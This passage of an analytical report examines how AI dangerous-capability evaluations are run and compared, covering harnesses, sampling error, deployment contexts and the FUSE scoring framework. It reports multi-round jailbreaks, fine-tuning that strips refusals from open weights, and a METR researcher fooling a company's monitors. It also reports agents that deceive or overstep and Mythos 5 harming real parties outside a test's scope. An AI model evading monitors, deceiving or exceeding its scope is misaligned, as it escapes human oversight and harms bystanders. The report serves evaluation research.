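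Testers must also choose how to mark the results. A program can check whether a model found a hidden string, but marking advice about a virus takes judgement, and testers often leave that to another model, which may be biased. Even when the answers and marks are the same, two tests can give different results if they combine the marks differently. McFadyen and colleagues normally counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models would reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one.

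One name can cover several versions of a model. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A table that listed only "Mythos Preview" could contain either version's result.

### Equal conditions or best performance?

Testers can make results easier to compare by giving every model the same prompt, tools and budget, but this may understate the capabilities of a model that needs different handling. This is a serious problem in a test for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can abandon the standard prompt and look for one that works better.

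ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how large the gap can be. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found that Astra's best score was 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and managing long records. The level of reasoning effort the testers selected also appeared to matter less with OpenAI's features. Scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across effort levels, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness.

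ARC Prize now publishes both results because the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure.

A developer has a strong reason to look for settings that raise its model's score on a reasoning test. It has less reason to do so on a test of whether the model can help with weapons, because a higher score may lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release. Standard test conditions alone would not solve this problem, since they might also fail to reveal the capability.

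ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens in its cyber tests to keep results comparable, but acknowledged that the limit made them succeed less often. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, has a guide for outside testers called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide recommends that testers always score answers with the same criteria and graders, but standardise how models generate those answers only as far as the purpose requires. A tester who wants to know how models respond to one particular prompt should keep that prompt fixed, while a tester who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt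 and settings to each model.

A tester who keeps adjusting a prompt until the model does well on certain questions may end up with a prompt that suits only those questions. The guide therefore advises testers to reserve some questions for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and reserving the other 20–30%. Testers should also record each change, the model version and the company that hosts the model, because hosts can run the same model in ways that materially change what it can do.

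This division makes sense because differences in marking do not reflect differences between the models. But it does not specify how much adjustment is enough. If one tester spends a month on a model and another spends an afternoon, their scores partly measure the testers' effort. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a shared procedure can still fail to bring out what a model can do.

They propose reporting performance across a wide range of computing budgets and comparing models at equal budgets. Suppose that model X solves 40% of tasks on a small budget and 45% on a large one, while model Y solves 35% and 70%. A single test at the small budget would make X look more dangerous. Results at both budgets would show that X is slightly more useful to an attacker with little money, while Y is much more useful to a well-funded one. But testing at large budgets is expensive, and testers would still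 have to choose which harness to use.

### When governments ran the same tests

The network has tried common testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and reports no published exercise after those. The third was about agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Bodies from eight countries and the European Commission took part, but the United States did not. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the third exercise's main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

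*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise. In its cybersecurity part, testers from the UK, the European Union and Australia ran two openly released models, which the report calls E and F, on capture-the-flag tasks from two public benchmarks, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 professional-level tasks). All testers started from the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then varied them one at a time.

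| Change | Model E's success rate | Model F's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From Intercode to Cybench | 67.5% to 10.5% | 56.5% to 8.2% |
| Prompt asks for explicit reasoning (Intercode) | 67.5% to 62.0% | 56.5% to 55.6% |
| Prompt includes a worked example (Intercode) | 67.5% to 62.8% | 56.5% to 50.8% |
| Temperature rises from 0.55 to 1.15 (Intercode) | Falls by about 39% of its value | Little effect |
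| Token limit doubles to 5 million | Almost no gain | Almost no gain on Intercode; no Cybench data |
| Testers remove one tool | Slight fall, largest without the command-line tools | Slight fall |

The choice of benchmark mattered most. A tester who used only Intercode would report that Model E solved two-thirds of the tasks, while one who used only Cybench would report about a tenth. Both could accurately call their result a cyber capability score.

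Changes to the prompt and tools had no statistically significant effect, but this is weak evidence that they do not matter, because the testers tried only two variations of each and the uncertainty was large. The models also found ways around missing tools, for example by running system commands from inside a Python program. On Intercode, Model F used about 120 times as many tokens without its Python tool, so with a lower token limit, removing the tool could have greatly reduced its score.

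Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected Model E strongly and Model F hardly at all, although the report's closing summary swaps the two. Model F had other settings that restricted its choice of words, and these may have reduced the effect of temperature. If so, the two models were tested under different conditions even when their temperatures were the same.

The joint exercise's finding on token limits is compatible with AISI's later results, because the exercise only doubled the budget, whereas AISI raised it twentyfold and tested more capable models. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet more tokens barely helped because it tended to repeat plans that had already failed. Seah and colleagues warn that a limit high enough for these models may be too low for better ones.

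Some failures had little to do with the models' ability. One Intercode prompt gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. The testers found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

In the other part of the exercise, Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud and leaks of sensitive information. People from the participating institutes marked the results, and two other models marked them separately. Depending on the language, one of these automated judges disagreed with the human marks on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The human markers also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's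 personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

The Farsi results show that a model can pass a safety test because it is incompetent rather than safe. On tasks about sensitive information, one model passed about eight percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed these results concluded that the model was less able to follow malicious instructions and use the necessary tools in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

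### How large a difference could be chance?

Seah and colleagues caution that a gap of two percentage points in the Singapore-led tests amounts to only about three tasks. The questions in any test are a sample of those a tester could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. This is called sampling error.

Suppose that one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 66 of a separate 100 drawn from the same pool. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would typically vary from sample to sample, is:

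√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 100) ≈ 0.068

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 13 percentage points. The observed difference is 6 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a 7-point lead for the first model to a 19-point lead for the second. The test was too small to establish whether the models differ. Reducing the margin to 6 points would take about 500 questions per model.

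Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This omission matters most for difficult tests, which tend to have few tasks because good ones are expensive to write. Cybench has 40 tasks, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the score.

In the joint exercise, repeating the same tasks reduced uncertainty over the first five attempts, after which it levelled off. More attempts give a better estimate of how often a model solves those particular tasks, but no information about tasks outside the set. The margin also does not account for differences in how testers ran the models. Astra's best score differed by 37 points between the two harnesses, almost three times the margin in the example above.

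Testers can often get a more precise comparison without adding questions by giving both models the same ones and comparing the answers one by one. Suppose the second model gets eight questions right that the first gets wrong, the first gets two right that the second gets wrong, and they have the same result on the other 90. The difference is still 6 points, but the margin of error falls from 13 points to about 6. Outsiders can make this calculation only if testers publish the result for each question as well as the total.

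## How does the place a model is used change its risk?

How dangerous a model will be once people start using it depends partly on the deployment context, which a developer can change in a day without changing the model. Two testers could therefore agree on every task, setting and margin of error and still not know how dangerous the model will be in use.

### One model in four contexts

Suppose a company has built a very capable model. It could offer the model to the public, with filters that block dangerous requests or divert them to a weaker model. It could give approved organisations, such as security firms, access with fewer filters. It could publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, so that anyone with suitable computers could run a copy. Or the company's own staff could use the model as an agent that writes code and runs experiments.

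| | Public service | Vetted access | Downloadable weights | Agent inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone with an account | Organisations the company has approved | Anyone with suitable computers | Staff, and other agents |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters, limits on use | Checks on users, with fewer filters | Refusal training, which users can remove | Restricted permissions, code review, security |
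| Tools | Those the company and its customers connect | Often specialist software | Anything the user connects | Possibly the company's own code, computers and research |
| Monitoring | The company can check requests and answers | The same, and the company knows who the users are | None by the developer | The company can record what agents do |
| Can the company reverse it? | Yes, by tightening filters or closing the service | Yes, by withdrawing approval | No, because copies remain in circulation | Yes, unless an agent has escaped its control |
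| Measures that stop applying | Capability without safeguards, as a guide to what users get | Block rate of the public filters | Filter scores, account bans, usage records | Share of outsiders' harmful requests that get through |

The most dangerous context depends on the threat. For an attack by a malicious stranger, downloadable weights are probably the most dangerous, and the internal agent matters least because strangers cannot reach it. For loss of control, the order may be reversed, because an internal agent can work on the systems that train and secure its successors. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model is less likely to come from outside use than from internal use. A single "deployment risk" score would have to average these two rankings, so it would not describe either threat.

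### What removing a filter does

An example with invented numbers shows how much risk can change while a model's capability stays the same. Suppose a public service receives 10,000 requests a year for help with a serious attack, and 30% of the model's answers to such requests would be good enough to help. In the first case, filters let 2% of the requests through. In the second, the company removes the filters and the model answers every request. In the third, the company offers the unfiltered model only to organisations it has vetted, and just 20 harmful requests a year arrive, perhaps from a dishonest employee or a stolen account.

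| Context | Harmful requests a year | Share answered | Useful share of answers | Useful answers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, with filters | 10,000 | 2% | 30% | 60 |
| Public, without filters | 10,000 | 100% | 30% | 3,000 |
| Vetted, without filters | 20 | 100% | 30% | 6 |

Removing the filters multiplies the useful answers by 50, yet a capability test would give the model 30% in every case. A safeguard score would also mislead anyone comparing the first and third cases, because the vetted service answers every harmful request but still gives a tenth as much dangerous help as the filtered public one.

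The calculation treats each request as a separate event, but a determined attacker will try again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting past the filter, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. A company that notices the pattern and closes the account after five attempts cuts that to about 10%. The same filter can therefore give different protection depending on the monitoring behind it.

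A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". The models' abilities had not changed, but Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic sells one model in two of these contexts. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products, released on 9 November, share the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it.

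Even a single model, Claude Fable 5.2, is used in several contexts with different monitoring. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, when the safeguards flag a request, an older and less capable model usually answers it (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). Businesses that use Fable through its API have to set up this fallback themselves. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, but for now some eligible customers can use the model without that retention.

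The published scores do not cover both products equally.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research at a computer) | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | Not given | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | Not given | 89.6% |
| Protein design | Not given | 85.1% |

Mythos and Fable perform nearly equally on ordinary scientific work, but Anthropic gives results on the more dangerous subjects only for Mythos. This makes sense for finding out what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes testing without safeguards as standard for cybersecurity. However, there is no figure for how much help an ordinary Fable user could get with a cyberattack. The same page also lists a score of 61% on CyScenarioBench for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but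 the 15-point gap between this and Mythos's score is not a valid comparison of the two models because, according to a footnote, each company's score comes from different tasks.

Tests with human experts raise the same problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an Anthropic exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete difficult biology projects with Mythos. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of the 16 participants said that they could not have finished in time without Mythos. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures describe what approved specialists can do with loose safeguards. A member of the public whose questions went to Opus 5 would have been using that model instead of Mythos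 for much of the project.

Safeguards can also lower scores on harmless work. The previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also had the same weights as each other, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, according to the software blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). paddo attributes the loss to cybersecurity filters that reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A benchmark run on the public product would have understated the model's capability, and a tester unaware of the filters might have concluded that Anthropic had released a weaker model.

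How often safeguards are triggered is a poor guide to their strength. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when the first Fable model launched in June, reports that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most of those sessions were presumably harmless. A filter that caught every dangerous request could produce that figure, but so could one that caught none and often mistook harmless questions for dangerous ones.

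Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, found a low level, and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because both products use the same model. The inference is sound as long as the model is used in similar situations in both products. It is weaker for tendencies that appear only in some situations, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats such tendencies as a separate source of danger. For example, a security firm that gives Mythos hacking tools and a long task puts it in situations that few Fable users will create.

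### Weights that anyone can change

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the safeguards described so far. Filters run on the provider's computers, outside the model, so people who download the model run it without them. Refusal training changes the weights, but anyone who has them can train the model further, on examples of dangerous questions with full answers, until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing than the original training.

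The published version is therefore the wrong one to test. If it refuses every question on a virology test, it will score zero, which doesn't show what it can do once someone has removed the refusals. Developers who take the problem seriously make the altered version themselves. They may train away only the refusals, or also train the model to be good at the dangerous task, as a well-funded attacker might.

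OpenAI took the more demanding approach before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss on biology tasks related to creating threats, with web browsing, and on capture-the-flag tasks in cybersecurity. Even then, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below its High level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other downloadable models. METR reviewed the method and published a summary that October.

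The comparison with o3 is more reassuring about capability than about risk. People could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, where the company could filter requests and ban accounts. An altered copy of gpt-oss has no such protection, so it could give more dangerous help than o3 even if it is less capable, as the invented figures above illustrate.

Developers can also try to make the alteration harder. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch. They attacked the models by training them on the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. For open-weight models, this kind of test measures how much work an attacker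 must do, which a filter's block rate cannot show.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A test without web access would have missed this, and the developer of a downloadable model cannot control whether users connect a search tool.

Publishing a model's weights also makes the timing of a test more important. In summer 2026, what paddo calls an export ban cut off users' access to Fable 5 until Anthropic restored it in July. Nobody could have suspended a downloadable model that way. Users will keep running today's weights with better software and larger computing budgets than any tester had on the day of release, and the UK institute's cyber tests showed how much a larger budget can improve a model's performance. A threshold for publishing weights therefore needs a wider safety margin than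 one for a service the company can shut down.

### When the company is the user

Developers often use their best models internally before, and sometimes instead of, releasing them. The main risk is then that agents with access to the company's systems could do serious damage that staff would not notice or could not stop. Scores for filters and jailbreaks matter little for internal use.

In February and March 2026, METR examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Unlike a normal pre-release test, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published that May, assesses companies over a period of time, regardless of which models they release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored them. METR asked the same three questions about all four companies.

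| Question | Meaning | Evidence METR used |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could the agents carry out? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, information on how companies use agents |
| Motive | Might the agents attempt such actions? | Real incidents of deception and overreach, companies' training incentives, attack tests |
| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards? | Details of monitoring, tests of how far the models' reasoning can mislead, a trial attack on one company's monitors |

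The harm in question was a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they could not have made it robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made stopping it a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

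The evidence on motive is the most relevant to a common metric. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of propensity or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It relied more on incidents, and rated each by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it did to avoid detection. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped when a task was hard, but METR knew of none that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. These ratings depend on which incidents companies notice and pass on, so a company with poor monitoring might report fewer incidents and look safer.

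To assess how much opportunity a hostile model would have, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as one. The researcher could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But those monitors would have caught the researcher's notes and planning almost immediately if they had read them the way they read a model's reasoning. METR inferred that the same attack would be very hard for current models. This conclusion depends on both the monitoring and the models' need to reason in readable text to do difficult work, so testing only the monitors or only the models would not have produced it.

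METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and could have withheld non-public details about itself. METR also says that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and did not need for its main conclusion, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Outsiders therefore have a common set of questions and one verdict for the group, but cannot tell which of the four companies was the most dangerous.

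METR's later reviews do concern a single company. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

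A standard report on internal use should state whether a "low" risk rating depends on good monitoring or on the model's limited capabilities. A rating that depends on monitoring may still hold for the next model, but one that depends on limited capabilities could be out of date as soon as a more capable model arrives.

To assess the risk from automated AI research, testers have to measure the company itself, since progress depends on its staff and computing power as well as its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If that estimate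 measures the same thing as Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, the true figure could be above or below the threshold. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision to treat the threshold as not yet met for Mythos 5.2.

Outsiders can't easily settle that dispute. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers can't retrace how it reached them. A more basic obstacle, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

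Companies' formal commitments may not cover internal deployment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the framework the company wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the framework on grounds of flexibility.

### Should testers examine whole systems?

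Testers could examine the complete system around a model rather than the model alone. The Singapore AI Safety Institute argues for this in a contribution to the international network of government testing bodies. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises Singapore's argument that tests should mirror how people interact with an entire system in the real world. Testers would identify the risks relevant to that system, build a realistic environment and assemble representative data. They would then measure the outcome and how the system reached it, using fixed rules, AI judges and human reviewers.

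Measuring how a system reaches an outcome matters most for agents. Suppose an agent has to update a customer's record and succeeds by using a password it found in someone else's files. The agent would pass a test that checks only the record, so a test has to examine the steps as well to detect the security breach.

Fable 5.1 is another reason to test whole systems. According to paddo, in every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the product, the answer came from the fallback model that takes over when the safeguards flag a request. A test of the main model alone, however thorough, would not have covered the fallback model.

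Realistic tests can themselves do harm. In summer 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task with internet access and with Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI had enabled internet access deliberately, as it did for all its cyber tests at the time, but has since stopped doing so. In four other incidents, testers thought their tests were sealed off, but a misconfiguration had connected the Claude models to the open internet.

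The main practical objection is the number of contexts. Three groups of users, four sets of tools, three safeguard settings and three levels of monitoring already make 108 combinations. With 100 tasks and ten attempts at each, one model would need 108,000 runs, some of which may take hours. Customers also build products that the developer has never seen, and any of these may change at any time.

Testers don't need to run every combination. The French institute, INESIA, advises them to start by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. They can then look for warning signs with light tests and investigate further only where they find some. For misuse, testers can measure capability once without safeguards and treat the result as a ceiling, since filters can only reduce what users get from the model. Each context would then need only an estimate of how much the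 safeguards hold back and how many people try to misuse the model. This shortcut fails if a context adds something the original test lacked, such as better tools. It also fails for propensity, because a model that behaves well in one setting may behave badly in another.

A further reply is to fix a few reference contexts and test every model in those. Crash tests for cars work in a similar way. The laboratory fixes the speed and the barrier, and each manufacturer supplies its own airbags. For AI, the reference might fix the following conditions, while the developer supplied the model and its safeguards:

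- a member of the public with a new account, a set number of attempts and no special tools
- an approved specialist with professional software, including one whose account an attacker has stolen
- an attacker who has the weights and a stated budget for further training
- an agent with stated permissions inside a simulated company

This would fill some of the gaps described above. Fable and Mythos would each have a cybersecurity score for the context where people use them, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's results would come from the same tasks. A downloadable model would have a result for its altered form. A buyer whose use differed from all four contexts could at least start from the result for the closest one. The EU's code of practice already expects developers to consider how a model will be used.

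The proposal suits the first three contexts better than the fourth. Testers can imitate a stranger with a new account fairly well, and they can perform the attack on open weights as specified. They can use a simulated company to measure what an agent is able to do, but not to check whether the monitors at a real company work. METR could test that only by putting someone inside. A model may also recognise a familiar simulation and behave better in it. Even for public services, someone would have to update the tools and budgets as those of attackers improve, and keep running tests with the old settings for a while so that results from different years can be compared.

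## Can dangerous capability be measured on one scale for all models?

Even with agreed reference contexts, testers would have to choose what to measure. Researchers have tried three main ways to put models on a common scale. FUSE, a framework from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, gives each model a profile of several scores. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. Uplift trials measure how much better people do with a model than without one. Each allows some comparisons between models, but none ranks all models by how dangerous they are.

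### Several scores for each model

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an attacker along a path to misuse. The attacker is assumed to have a general scientific education but no weapons expertise or laboratory, and can only send requests to a commercial service. The attacker needs hazardous knowledge, a way past the safeguards, and an answer detailed enough to act on. Earlier tests usually covered one of these stages, and each test used its own models and scale. *FUSE* tests the same models at every stage.

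| Entry | What testers do | Scale | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ask 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry | Logits | More danger |
| Defence | Run 298 conversations in which an automated attacker presses harder over five rounds | 0 to 100 | Less danger |
| Harm: share withheld | Send 200 open-ended requests and count refusals and blank replies | 0 to 100% | Less danger |
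| Harm: severity | Score the answers that the model does give for how usable they are | 0 to 100 | More danger |

For knowledge, FUSE uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places questions and test-takers on the same scale. The probability that model t answers question i correctly is:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(θₜ − bᵢ)))

Here θₜ is the model's knowledge, bᵢ is the difficulty of the question, and exp is the exponential function. The constant c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 because each question has four options. Knowledge and difficulty are both in logits, a unit based on the logarithm of the odds. A model whose knowledge equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering it correctly, and one more logit of knowledge raises the chance to about 80%.

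Jin and colleagues first work out each question's difficulty from pᵢ, the share of the tested models that got it right:

bᵢ = log((1 − pᵢ) / (pᵢ − 0.25))

They then find the value of θₜ that makes the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Under this formula, a correct answer to a question far above a model's level counts for less, because it was probably a guess. Finally, they shift the scale so the average model scores zero.

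This gives an interval scale, on which the gap between two models is meaningful but zero is only the average of the 12 models in the study. The estimated question difficulties also depend on those models. If 10 of them had answered a question correctly instead of 11, its estimated difficulty would rise by about 0.8 logits. Such errors largely cancel out over thousands of questions, and the ranking barely changed when Jin and colleagues left out one model at a time. Another team that tested different models would still get a different scale. Keeping some questions fixed would make it possible to link the two scales, but Jin and colleagues have so far tried this only on synthetic data.

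Most of the questions cover ordinary science, and some of these come from Chinese college entrance examinations. Only 304 concern specific hazards. The ranking stayed much the same when only those 304 were counted, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced GPT-5.5 in first place by a margin that could be due to chance.

The defence score is based on whole conversations because a model's first reply can be misleading. In one conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused the opening request in 20 characters but supplied a complete technical protocol by the fifth round. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives up to 25 points each for recognising the manipulation, containing dangerous information, staying coherent, and resisting until the end.

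### How often and how bad

FUSE reports harm as two numbers, the share of requests that a model answers and the average severity of those answers. Severity alone would not distinguish a model that almost never helps from one that always does, because it is scored only on the requests that a model answers. Jin and colleagues multiply the two numbers to get what they call expected harm, in points per request.

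Suppose model A withholds help on 95% of requests, and its answers have an average severity of 80. Model B withholds help on 60%, and its answers have an average severity of 50.

Expected harm of A = 0.05 × 80 = 4

Expected harm of B = 0.40 × 50 = 20

B ranks worse although its answers are milder. This ranking makes sense for a service that receives many unrelated requests, but it may be wrong for a single attacker who keeps trying. With fifty independent attempts, the attacker would have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer from A, and A's answers are more useful than B's.

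The calculation also treats one answer that scores 80 as equal to two that score 40. If an attacker needed instructions that score at least 70, A could supply them and B might never. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the product is a true expected value only if the points are proportional to real severity.

### Twelve models over 41 months

The models in the study came out between March 2023 and August 2026 and belong to four families. These seven show the range of results.

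| Model | Knowledge: biology, chemistry | Defence | Withheld | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −2.05, −4.09 | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.24, +0.02 | 60.2 | 1% | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.29, +0.56 | 89.9 | 14% | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.82, +0.45 | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| Kimi K3 | +1.04, +0.83 | 95.8 | 4.5% | 70.9 | 67.7 |
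| GPT-5.5 | +1.59, +1.21 | 96.3 | 12% | 72.8 | 64.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.37, +1.11 | 99.6 | 18% | 78.0 | 63.9 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 have almost the same average knowledge scores, yet their defence scores differ by 30 points. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation was 0.56 between knowledge and defence, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between defence and severity, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant. These results are a good reason not to substitute one score for another, but they cannot establish how closely the stages are related.

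Knowledge generally rose from one release to the next in every family. Defence improved from 65.3 to 96.3 in the GPT models, but only from 60.2 to 73.3 in the DeepSeek models. In each family with several releases, the newest model's answers scored higher on severity than the oldest's.

The low shares of withheld requests are not necessarily a sign of unsafe behaviour, because 150 of the 200 requests come from two general benchmarks on laboratory safety and laboratory protocols.

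Blank replies complicate the comparison further. Three Claude Opus models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of conversation turns, probably because a filter outside the model had removed the reply. FUSE counts a blank as a successful defence, which is reasonable for measuring what a user of that service receives. If only visible refusals count as withholding, Claude Opus 4.8's expected harm rises from 63.9 to 77.2 and GPT-5.5's from 64.1 to 66.3, so two models that were nearly equal are 11 points apart. A buyer might reasonably use the first figure, which describes the service, and a researcher the second, which is closer to describing the model itself.

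### The automated judge

To check the AI judge, Jin and colleagues had three specialists in chemical and biological safety score 50 conversations and 50 answers without knowing which model had produced them or how the judge had scored them. The specialists agreed closely with one another, with intraclass correlations of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The judge ranked the items in a broadly similar order to the experts, with a correlation of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But it scored 23.8 points higher than they did on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm. This bias makes safeguards look stronger, and answers more dangerous, than they are. On the 50 conversations, the judge's average defence score was 82.5 and the experts' was about 59, so a regulator who required a score of 70 would pass the models using the judge's scores but fail them using the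 experts'.

Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct this. The judge's defence score was typically 3.5 points too high for conversations that the experts considered safe, but 46 points too high for unsafe ones, which matter most. The judge's harm scores, by contrast, were closest to the experts' on the most dangerous answers.

The judge may also favour or penalise particular developers. GPT-4o-mini scored GPT models' answers 7.9 points higher for harm than five other AI judges did on average, but scored other families' answers only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. All 12 models' severity scores fall within 8.6 points of each other, so a bias of this size could change much of the ranking. The defence ranking, however, hardly changed between judges. Jin and colleagues accept that their scores can rank models but cannot measure absolute risk.

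### Why FUSE has no total

Jin and colleagues do not add the entries together, because the sum of a logit, a score out of 100 and a percentage would have no meaning. Higher knowledge scores also indicate more danger, while higher defence scores indicate less. Averaging the entries on a common scale of 0 to 100 would require deciding how many points of defence offset one point of knowledge, which depends on the threat. Defence matters little for a downloadable model whose safeguards an attacker can remove, but a great deal for a closed service.

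Expected harm is the closest measure FUSE has to a total score, and it has a similar weakness. Severity varied so little that ranking models by expected harm was almost the same as ranking them by how often they withheld help.

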